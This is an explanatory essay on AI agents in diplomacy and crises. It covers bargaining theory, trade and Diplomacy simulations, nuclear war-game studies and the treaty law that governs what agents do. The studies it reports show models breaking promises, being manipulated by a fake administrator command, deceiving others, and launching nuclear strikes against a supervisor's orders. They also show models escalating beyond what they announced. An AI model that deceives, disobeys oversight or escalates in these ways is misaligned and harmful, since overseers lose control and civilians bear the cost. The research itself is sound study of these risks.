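Governments can also fight when neither has secrets. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year and each government values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year but 0.8 from next year on. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the territory forever.

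If B fights now, it gets an average of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A will be strong enough next year to demand 90% of the territory permanently, and B will do no better by fighting then. B's remaining 10% is worth 0.9 today. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B gets only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by waiting, so it attacks.

A permanent split giving B 70% would have been better for both. B would get 7 instead of 6, and A would get 3 instead of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. But A can't guarantee that it won't demand more later. In this model, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack by A.

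An advantage from striking first can have a similar effect. If A's chance of winning is 0.75 when A attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war by itself, but it narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems more dangerous.

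AI agents do little to solve the commitment problem. Programs that read each other's code can make binding promises as long as they keep running, but a government can replace its program, and usually no court can stop it. AI could also make the problem worse by shifting power quickly, as in the example, or by rewarding whoever moves first.

Fearon mentions that a rising government can give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did this by compensating one another for territorial gains.

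### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Only one prince could be king, but Fearon points out that governments in such disputes can usually pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Even Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts and avoid a war. When governments don't try these options, the reason is usually domestic politics.

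Powell (2006) argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. For example, two governments could toss a coin for a city, but the loser might fight for it anyway.

AI agents could probably help most with this cause, because they can quickly search thousands of packages that combine money, territory and trade. They would first have to get better at exchanging concessions, since the agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested often gave away what the other side valued without asking for anything in return. A legislature could also still reject the package they found.

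### Deals that also have to pass at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one and with legislators, ministries, interest groups and advisers at the other. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win enough support at home a "win-set". An agreement has to be in both countries' win-sets, and neither country can amend it without reopening the talks. Dictators also need support at home, since an army or a ministry can block a deal.

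In the first territory example, suppose A's legislature rejects any split that gives A less than 0.6. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, which probably gets A a better deal. American negotiators used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal talks, warning that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if B's legislature also refuses to give A more than 0.55, no deal is possible.

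Domestic politics can also produce deals. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to end domestic oil price controls. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus he privately favored. American negotiators occasionally invited other countries to put more pressure on the United States.

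An AI agent following Germany's official mandate would have argued against the stimulus. An American agent that asked foreigners for more pressure would have looked disloyal by Liu's test. Perfectly obedient agents might therefore have blocked a deal that each leader considered good for their country.

Putnam suggests treating "the state" as plural because its leaders disagree about what the country needs. An AI agent could estimate which terms a legislature would accept and warn negotiators about the rest. But someone has to make the political decision of whether the agent represents the finance ministry, the head of government or the legislature.

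A divided government may also fail to keep its word. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for breaking a promise because the government couldn't get the deal approved at home. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato, for example, could not deliver what he had promised President Nixon on textiles. The other side often can't tell whether a government was unable or unwilling to comply. AI agents could add to the confusion, because a government that regretted a deal could say its agent had misunderstood what the legislature would accept.

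### TradeWar, from conversation to tariffs

A trade deal can disappoint even when both governments approve it, for example because a concession is too vague to change anything or the exporter can't produce enough. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries to measure how much agents' deals are worth after the talks end.

Each game covers five years, divided into quarters. A country knows its own shortages and trade targets and sees everyone's tariffs, but has to guess how badly the others need a deal. In the first quarter of each year, countries can invite each other to negotiate. If two countries meet, they set an agenda and then bargain for up to 50 rounds.

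If both sides agree, software converts the proposal into terms that specify the parties, the product, the importer and exporter, the type of change, its size and how long it lasts. A term can change an importer's tariff or the share of its purchases that comes from a particular supplier. The software rejects unworkable terms, such as those for a product the countries don't trade or shares that add up to more than 100%. The agreement has no effect unless both countries also sign it.

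A deal between two countries can hurt a third. Suppose an importer buys 20% of its machinery from C, 50% from D and 30% from E, then promises C a 30% share. The software cuts D's and E's shares proportionally, to 43.75% and 26.25%. At the end of each quarter, it calculates how much each exporter delivers. If an exporter's customers are entitled to more than it can produce, some get less than they agreed.

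Kong and colleagues scored each country from 0 to 100 on a weighted mix of economic growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress toward its import and export targets. They had five kinds of agent compete in 100 games, with one kind running three countries and another the other three.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
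| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| Language model that remembers earlier talks in the game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, runs on the same language model as the two above it in the table. It records what its signed deals delivered, profiles each counterpart's reliability, and uses both to plan its next offers. The plain language model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1, while TACTIC scored 68.8.

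Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what deals are worth. The averages only partly support this, because the five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate as by economic score.

Their examples of single negotiations are more persuasive. In one, a country that needed to export more machinery won a broad promise of market access. This counted as an agreement, but the unmet part of its export target fell only from 24% to 21% over the year. In another, with the same starting gap, the importing country would sign only limited, specific terms. The two countries agreed on a particular import share and tariff cut, and the unmet part fell to 10%.

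TACTIC learned to make this kind of change. In an early game, it asked for a larger share of another country's vehicle imports and achieved almost nothing. In a later game, it proposed a modest increase in machinery's share and a small tariff cut, and the unmet part of its machinery target fell from 22% to 9%.

Over 20 games in a row against the plain language model, TACTIC's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three to 73.2 in the last three. A version with no memory between games reached 65.2. But those games cover 100 simulated years under fixed economic rules, and no real trade ministry gets that much practice. TACTIC also coped better with shocks. When an energy exporter lost half its capacity, TACTIC's score fell by 25% and the plain language model's fell by 42%.

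All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models might do much better without TACTIC's additions. Kong and colleagues designed TACTIC and the simulation together, and they acknowledge that different weights in the economic score could change the ranking. The simulation leaves out much of what Fearon and Putnam describe. The software automatically puts valid signed terms into effect, no legislature can reject them, and each country has a single score to maximize.

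### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each representing a European power, compete to control most of the board's 34 supply centers. They negotiate in private, with nothing to enforce their promises, and then submit their moves simultaneously.

Meta's AI system Cicero reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a language model trained on human games with a separate system for planning moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) write in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that later analysis credited Cicero's success mainly to strategy and less to how it communicated. They built software that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training.

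Duffy and colleagues checked how often four models kept their promises. Each model played eight games as France. GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and compared them with France's next moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35%, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51%. The table shows the range across the four models for each type of promise.

| Promise | Share broken |
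|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% to 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66% to 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that demanded little of them and broke those that would have limited their freedom. A simpler explanation is that language models playing this game often left their units where they were, which kept promises to stay out of the way but broke promises to attack. The game software also rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid in the main tests. They had particular trouble writing valid support orders, which may help explain why they broke so many promises of support.

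The scoring counts any failure to act as a broken promise, whether or not the model intended to deceive. It also relies on GPT-4o's judgments, which agreed 84% of the time when it judged 50 messages repeatedly with different settings.

These results are good evidence that a counterpart shouldn't rely on such a model's messages to predict its next move, but much weaker evidence about how often a government's agent would break a treaty. The game Diplomacy rewards players for betraying an ally at the right moment, while many governments expect to deal with each other for decades.

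The models were also easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral Small, a small model. Inserting a fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11%, while appeals to reason or fairness rarely worked. A foreign ministry that let an agent read messages from other governments would have to expect similar tricks.

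People who make specific proposals also seem to negotiate more successfully. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) analyzed messages from online Diplomacy games between humans. Of eight tactics, discussing particular moves had the strongest correlation with gaining supply centers that game year (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Better players may write better messages, so the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains. But the result fits TradeWar's finding that specific terms achieved more than friendly generalities.

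### What public tests leave out

Much of the public research on AI for foreign policy uses games of this kind. Seven of the 12 relevant papers that Pozniak and Sania found use strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins for real diplomacy. The other five cover more realistic subjects, such as war games, military decision support and territorial disputes. Judging by their titles, none of the five tests whether an agent can negotiate a trade agreement or a treaty. Pozniak and Sania's search ended in April 2026, before TradeWar appeared, but TradeWar would probably count as another stand-in.

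Pozniak and Sania note that simulations rarely measure whether an agreement lasts. Most also leave out how negotiators build trust, choose the order of their concessions and break deadlocks. Records of real talks would help researchers design better tests, but governments keep the most useful records secret.

They propose testing AI on small, well-defined tasks instead of asking whether a model is good at diplomacy in general. For example, a test of treaty drafting could check whether a model flags ambiguous clauses, keeps track of each side's obligations and refers doubtful cases to a person. Where possible, researchers would compare officials working alone, the model working alone, and both together. These tests suit the way governments are publicly known to use AI, as an adviser, but would reveal less about what happens when two governments' agents negotiate with each other.

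The gap may be smaller than it looks, because governments or their suppliers may run classified tests. The search also covered only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed relevant work.

### Reassuring a rival about powerful AI

Advanced AI could itself cause the kind of power shift that leads a weaker government to attack early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States seems about to develop AI that could threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But a rival that expected it might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would benefit from credibly promising restraint.

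Making a large sacrifice up front would not make the promise credible. Suppose a peaceful United States would gain 10 by avoiding an attack, while one that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain 50. The aggressive one would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so rivals could not use it to tell the two apart. Sacrifices that continue for years have the same weakness if the United States has to make them whatever it does.

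A penalty for breaking the promise works better in theory. A public pledge would put the United States' reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. The United States could also put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and a country that AI had made vastly richer might not mind losing them. A later president could have different aims.

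Another approach is to build AI that can't or won't help threaten other countries. Developers could write respect for national sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. This would be a signal, but far from a guarantee, because users often find ways around such rules. Rivals would probably pay attention to companies' models as well as the government's. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw a private company's achievement as evidence of American state power.

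A guarantee would be very hard to verify. A rival would need to know that the AI systems it could inspect were safe and that the United States had no secret ones. Inspections could reveal how to build powerful AI, which the United States would want to hide. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could cheaply undo its safety training after an inspection. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. Even a model that passed every inspection could help invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor without the same restrictions.

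A rival may decide against war without being certain that it is safe. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. If pledges and partial inspections reduce the last probability to 20%, the risk falls to 3%, which may be too low to justify a war.

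Restraint also only needs to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several imperfect measures with regular diplomacy. Talks alone are weak evidence of restraint, but they could let the United States find out whether a rival believed its promises before the rival decided to attack.

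## Crises and escalation between governments' agents

In a military crisis, a government may have minutes to decide what its rival is doing and how to respond. AI agents could respond faster than officials, which might help a government defend itself but would leave people less time to stop an escalation. No government has publicly said that it lets agents manage a confrontation with another government, so the evidence comes from scenarios and simulations.

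### How an escalation loop works

In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe a scenario in which one state's offensive cyber agent faces another state's defensive agent. The offensive agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it into the network faster. The defensive agent might learn that active defense, which can include striking back at the attacker's systems, works better than passive defense. Without human oversight, the two agents could escalate to cyberattacks with real-world consequences, even though each was carrying out its assigned task.

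Suppose state A's agent breaks into the network of a power company in state B. A only wants to spy, but it could use the same access to cut the power, so B's agent has to guess A's intent. Before the break-in, B put the chance that A was preparing an attack at 10%. If such break-ins are three times as likely when a state is preparing an attack as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance.

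An attack would cost B 100. B can prevent it by disabling the servers that A's agent is using, at a cost of 20, so B is better off responding whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%. B's agent therefore responds, even though A was probably only spying.

A sees its servers go down and has to guess what B intends. If it uses the same numbers, it also arrives at 25% and strikes back. B treats A's strike as new evidence and raises its estimate to 50%, then to 75% after A's next strike. Neither state wanted a fight, and each response made sense given what that side knew.

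The time for people to step in can also shrink. A government that fears being too slow may let its agent respond with fewer approvals. If the first response takes an hour and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole exchange takes less than two hours, however many moves it has, and an official who needs two hours to reach a minister would be too late to intervene.

### The first simulations

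*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run several invented nations at once. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a common method for making models safer.

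Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts by giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, better reasoning did not solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that these models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

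### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises between two opponents. In each game, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

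On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. The announcement, or signal, didn't have to match the action. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centers. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards.

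Payne also added accidents, which gave each action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models planned to exploit them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95% may be slightly too high as a measure of actual nuclear use, because some options above the threshold are threats to destroy cities, and Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

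All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

The models never made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the positions both sides held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats did little to make rivals back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

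A model's signals did not reliably predict its actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more extreme actions. Its rivals could see this pattern in their records but did not adapt.

### The effect of a deadline

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

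| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate against it. When there was a deadline, it exploited that expectation. In one game it held back for 18 turns while losing ground to Gemini. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilization, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

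*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) calls the deadline effect one of the findings most relevant to policy, because a model that seems cautious in one test could be aggressive in another. Payne suspects that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not a fixed limit. This would fit the earlier result for the model without such training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation.

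The evidence for the deadline effect is weak. Much of the reversal comes from six games between Claude and GPT-5.2, in which Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as Claude's about 6% of the time, and the same is true for GPT-5.2.

The games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the prompt said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the government faced destruction and the prompt said that "all options must be considered". The three all-out wars all happened in these two scenarios, so the models may have been responding to the wording as much as to the deadline. But in a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold and won, and that prompt had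 a deadline and a winner-takes-all rule but no such encouragement.

### Games that reward escalation

Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side took the more forceful action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A state that answered a tactical nuclear strike with a ceasefire proposal therefore lost more ground than one that answered with a conventional assault. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. The models received descriptions of the options without their numerical values, but could track changes in territory after each turn. The models may have refused to concede partly because conceding rarely helped them in the game.

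*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that AI agents' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute and let them set their own agendas. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

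The instruction in the third version resembles a mandate with a goal but no limits. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they caution that they can't tell whether goals explain the difference between their results and Payne's. Another difference is that their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less published work on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also bluff in public about how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

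These explanations are compatible. A model might have learned many arguments for escalation and use them mainly when instructed to win. Testing this would require running the same crisis many times while changing only the goal, then only the model.

### One model, very different answers

Two other tests in 2026 included GPT-5.2 and had very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

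In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) described a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the rival couldn't retaliate and the leadership expected to win. The prompt contained no mention of victims. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already certain to win.

The results of Payne's games fall somewhere in between. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64% of them but never deliberately chose all-out war. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and a benchmark question contains only one. Still, the model's behavior in any one of these tests was a poor predictor of its behavior in the others.

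Language also affected how often some models launched. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, its launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

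Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario in which it was winning.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The reasoning language had the larger effect. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often included moral consequences and human lives that were not in the prompt. Two governments that consult the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same crisis. But Touchent tested a single decision in an artificial game, so the size of the effect in a real advisory system is unknown.

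Models also give different advice to different countries. The models Jensen and colleagues tested chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), found a starker difference in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It ordered a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern.

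### Pressure inside an alliance

Most crisis simulations feature declared rivals. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) instead simulates the dispute over Greenland, in which NATO's strongest member pressures a weaker one. Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games.

All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams counted, and only three models ever achieved this. DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, through a series of moves that dealt with Denmark and bypassed Greenland.

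Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation nearly back to its normal level. A government could write similar limits into its agent's mandate, though it might be least inclined to do so when it is applying the pressure. The main results cover only English prompts, and Adl and Williams didn't have the budget to complete the full simulation.

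### From simulated crises to real ones

Panda and Reddie argue that researchers can learn about language models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. War games with human players are useful largely because the players bring professional experience, fear and loyalty, and can explain their decisions afterwards. Payne agrees that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But Payne points out that nuclear-armed states have been through few serious crises, so human restraint may be less reliable than its record suggests.

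Newer models have replaced the ones in Payne's games, and differences between versions of Claude in Fitoussi's test suggest that the old results may not apply to the new models. A government that wants to use a model in a crisis would probably have to test that exact version, with its own documents and instructions, under several kinds of pressure.

Human leaders would also decide whether to follow a model's advice to launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A leader can reject the advice or ask for other options. A leader can also call the rival, which none of the models in Payne's games could do.

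But advice can still do harm if it is inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader with ten minutes to decide may see only one of those answers and assume the model would give it every time. Scale AI, which worked on the benchmark, warns in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

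A government may also give up some human control on purpose. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less power to call them off.

War games can influence policy. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games involving language models should not inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that this use is safe. One concern is that a model often plays the states and also decides the outcomes of their ambiguous moves. If it describes a border patrol as an invasion, the crisis escalates even though no player chose to escalate. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers before anyone relies on them.

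### Whether agents could slow a crisis down

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. AI agents could speed up communication further by translating messages at once. They could also answer questions about an incident and draft dozens of possible settlements while officials slept. In the cyber example, A's agent could quickly tell B that it had only copied files.

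B would have little reason to believe this, since an attacker would make the same claim. A would need to offer evidence B could check, such as logs that neither side could have altered. If that evidence brought B's estimate of the chance of an attack below 20%, B would do better to wait. Fast communication helps most when agents can exchange proof as well as assurances, but a state may not want to share proof that reveals how its spying works.

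Payne's games were a poor test of this idea because the models could make public statements but couldn't reply to each other before acting. Other studies give some reason for hope. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models made choices similar to people's in the first rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, coordination and lower risk, though cooperative explanations don't guarantee cooperative actions.

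Fixed lists of options may also hide some of the models' restraint. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every option in a small sample of questions, the models did so 40 times and proposed something else. Most of the proposals resembled the models' usual answers. Of the 12 that didn't, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. On arms control, all 14 proposals were for conditional cooperation, which is how governments often negotiate.

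Users can also reduce escalation with changes that require little expertise. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two such changes in a war game lasting 14 simulated days. The experiment used one small model without safety training. It also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other goals, so a government could not tell from it whether an agent that escalates less would still defend its interests.

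Better forecasts could help if they kept leaders from overreacting. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its rival's next action fairly closely on 66% of turns. But the models' predictions were worst when accuracy mattered most. Before one surprise attack, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a threat. In another game, two steps from the end, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost to a nuclear ultimatum.

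Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI is more useful for exploring how a crisis could develop than for predicting its course. Keay supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then ran scenarios such as a conflict over Taiwan hundreds of times. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose a regional war, and their use mostly stayed limited. Human war games gave similar results, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the model had been given lessons from such games.

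Governments could also slow their agents directly. Suppose A and B agree that neither agent will strike back within an hour of an intrusion that has done no damage. Six moves would then take at least six hours, compared with less than two in the accelerating exchange described earlier. B's agent could still block the intruder inside its own network during the wait, but if the attack were real, it would lose the chance to disable A's servers early.

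Each side would also need to trust that the other's agent would keep to the delay. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. SIPRI's essay suggests testing agents from different providers together in neutral environments before anyone deploys them. Rival militaries would probably be reluctant to share their real agents, so they might have to start with commercial models and the simple rules they want every agent to follow.

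## Who answers for what a government's agent does

Suppose country A has one AI agent negotiating tariffs with country B and another defending its power grid against hackers. The first agent agrees to cut tariffs by 15 percentage points, although its mandate allowed only 10. The second traces an intrusion to servers in B and disables them, and a hospital that uses the same servers loses its patient records. International law already has rules for people who do such things. An envoy with no authority can't bind their country to a treaty, but a country is usually responsible for damage its soldiers cause, even when they disobey orders.

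### Whether "we accept" can make a treaty

The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never ratified it but treats many of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as a legal duty. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so an exchange of messages can qualify. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided that minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. The court relied on the text and the circumstances rather than the minister's intentions, and it could judge an agent's message the same way.

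Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their country without showing papers. Other representatives normally need "full powers", a document that names them as the state's representative, unless the governments involved evidently meant to do without one. The Convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons", which suggests that an AI agent can't hold them.

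On a strict reading, the agent's acceptance has no legal effect. On a looser reading, the agent only passes on the consent of the official who set its mandate, as a telegraph would. Article 11 supports the looser reading, because it lets states express consent by any means they agree on. Private law scholars are similarly divided. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats AI agents as tools, whereas *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that some scholars would hold the agents themselves accountable under certain conditions.

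The looser reading works well if an official has told the agent to accept any cut of up to 10 points, but less well if a language model agrees to a clause that no official foresaw, because nobody in the government consented to it. Unless A had announced that its agent could accept a deal, B would be safest treating the message as a proposal.

If the agent had no authority, A can confirm the deal afterwards under Article 8. In 1951, one delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority only from Norway. The convention still needed ratification, so Sweden could fix the problem by ratifying it. A government can also confirm a deal by acting on it. If A's customs software automatically applied the lower tariff for six months, B could argue that A had confirmed the agent's acceptance, and A would answer that no official had noticed.

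Now suppose the agent did have authority to accept, but only cuts of up to 10 points. Under Article 47, a state can't escape a deal because its representative ignored such a limit, unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. Telling B the limit would reveal A's reservation value. Without revealing any number, A could instead announce that every acceptance needs a minister's confirmation. Diplomats already do this by signing "ad referendum", which counts as a full signature only after their government confirms it.

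A might instead claim that its agent made a mistake. Article 48 lets a state cancel its consent if it was wrong about a fact that was an essential basis of the deal, but not if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the ICJ rejected Thailand's claim that it had accepted a border map in error, because competent officials had seen the map and could have checked it. B would likewise argue that A should have checked its agent's figures, since language models are known to make mistakes.

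Article 49 covers fraud by another negotiating state. If B hid instructions to A's agent in a draft agreement, A would have a strong argument for cancelling its consent, provided it could prove who wrote the hidden text. If an outsider planted the text without B's knowledge, Article 49 wouldn't apply, and A would have to rely on the weaker claim of error.

### Promises that need no reply

A government can also bind itself through public statements, without a treaty. In the early 1970s, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. French leaders publicly announced that the 1974 tests would be the last atmospheric ones. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the court held that these statements bound France, although nobody had accepted them and France had received nothing in return.

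In theory, an agent could therefore commit its government with a single public message. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, gave the most weight to the French president's own words, and said that courts should narrowly interpret statements that limit a state's freedom. In a 2006 case between Congo and Rwanda, it accepted that ministers other than the foreign minister can sometimes bind their state on matters within their field. A trade ministry would probably take a greater risk by publishing its agent's promises on its official website than by having the agent make them in a private negotiation.

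### Damage to another country's network

The hospital case falls under the Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles without turning them into a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law. The Commission explains in its commentary that authority to make commitments for a state has nothing to do with attribution. So A can be responsible for what an agent does even if the agent could never have signed a treaty.

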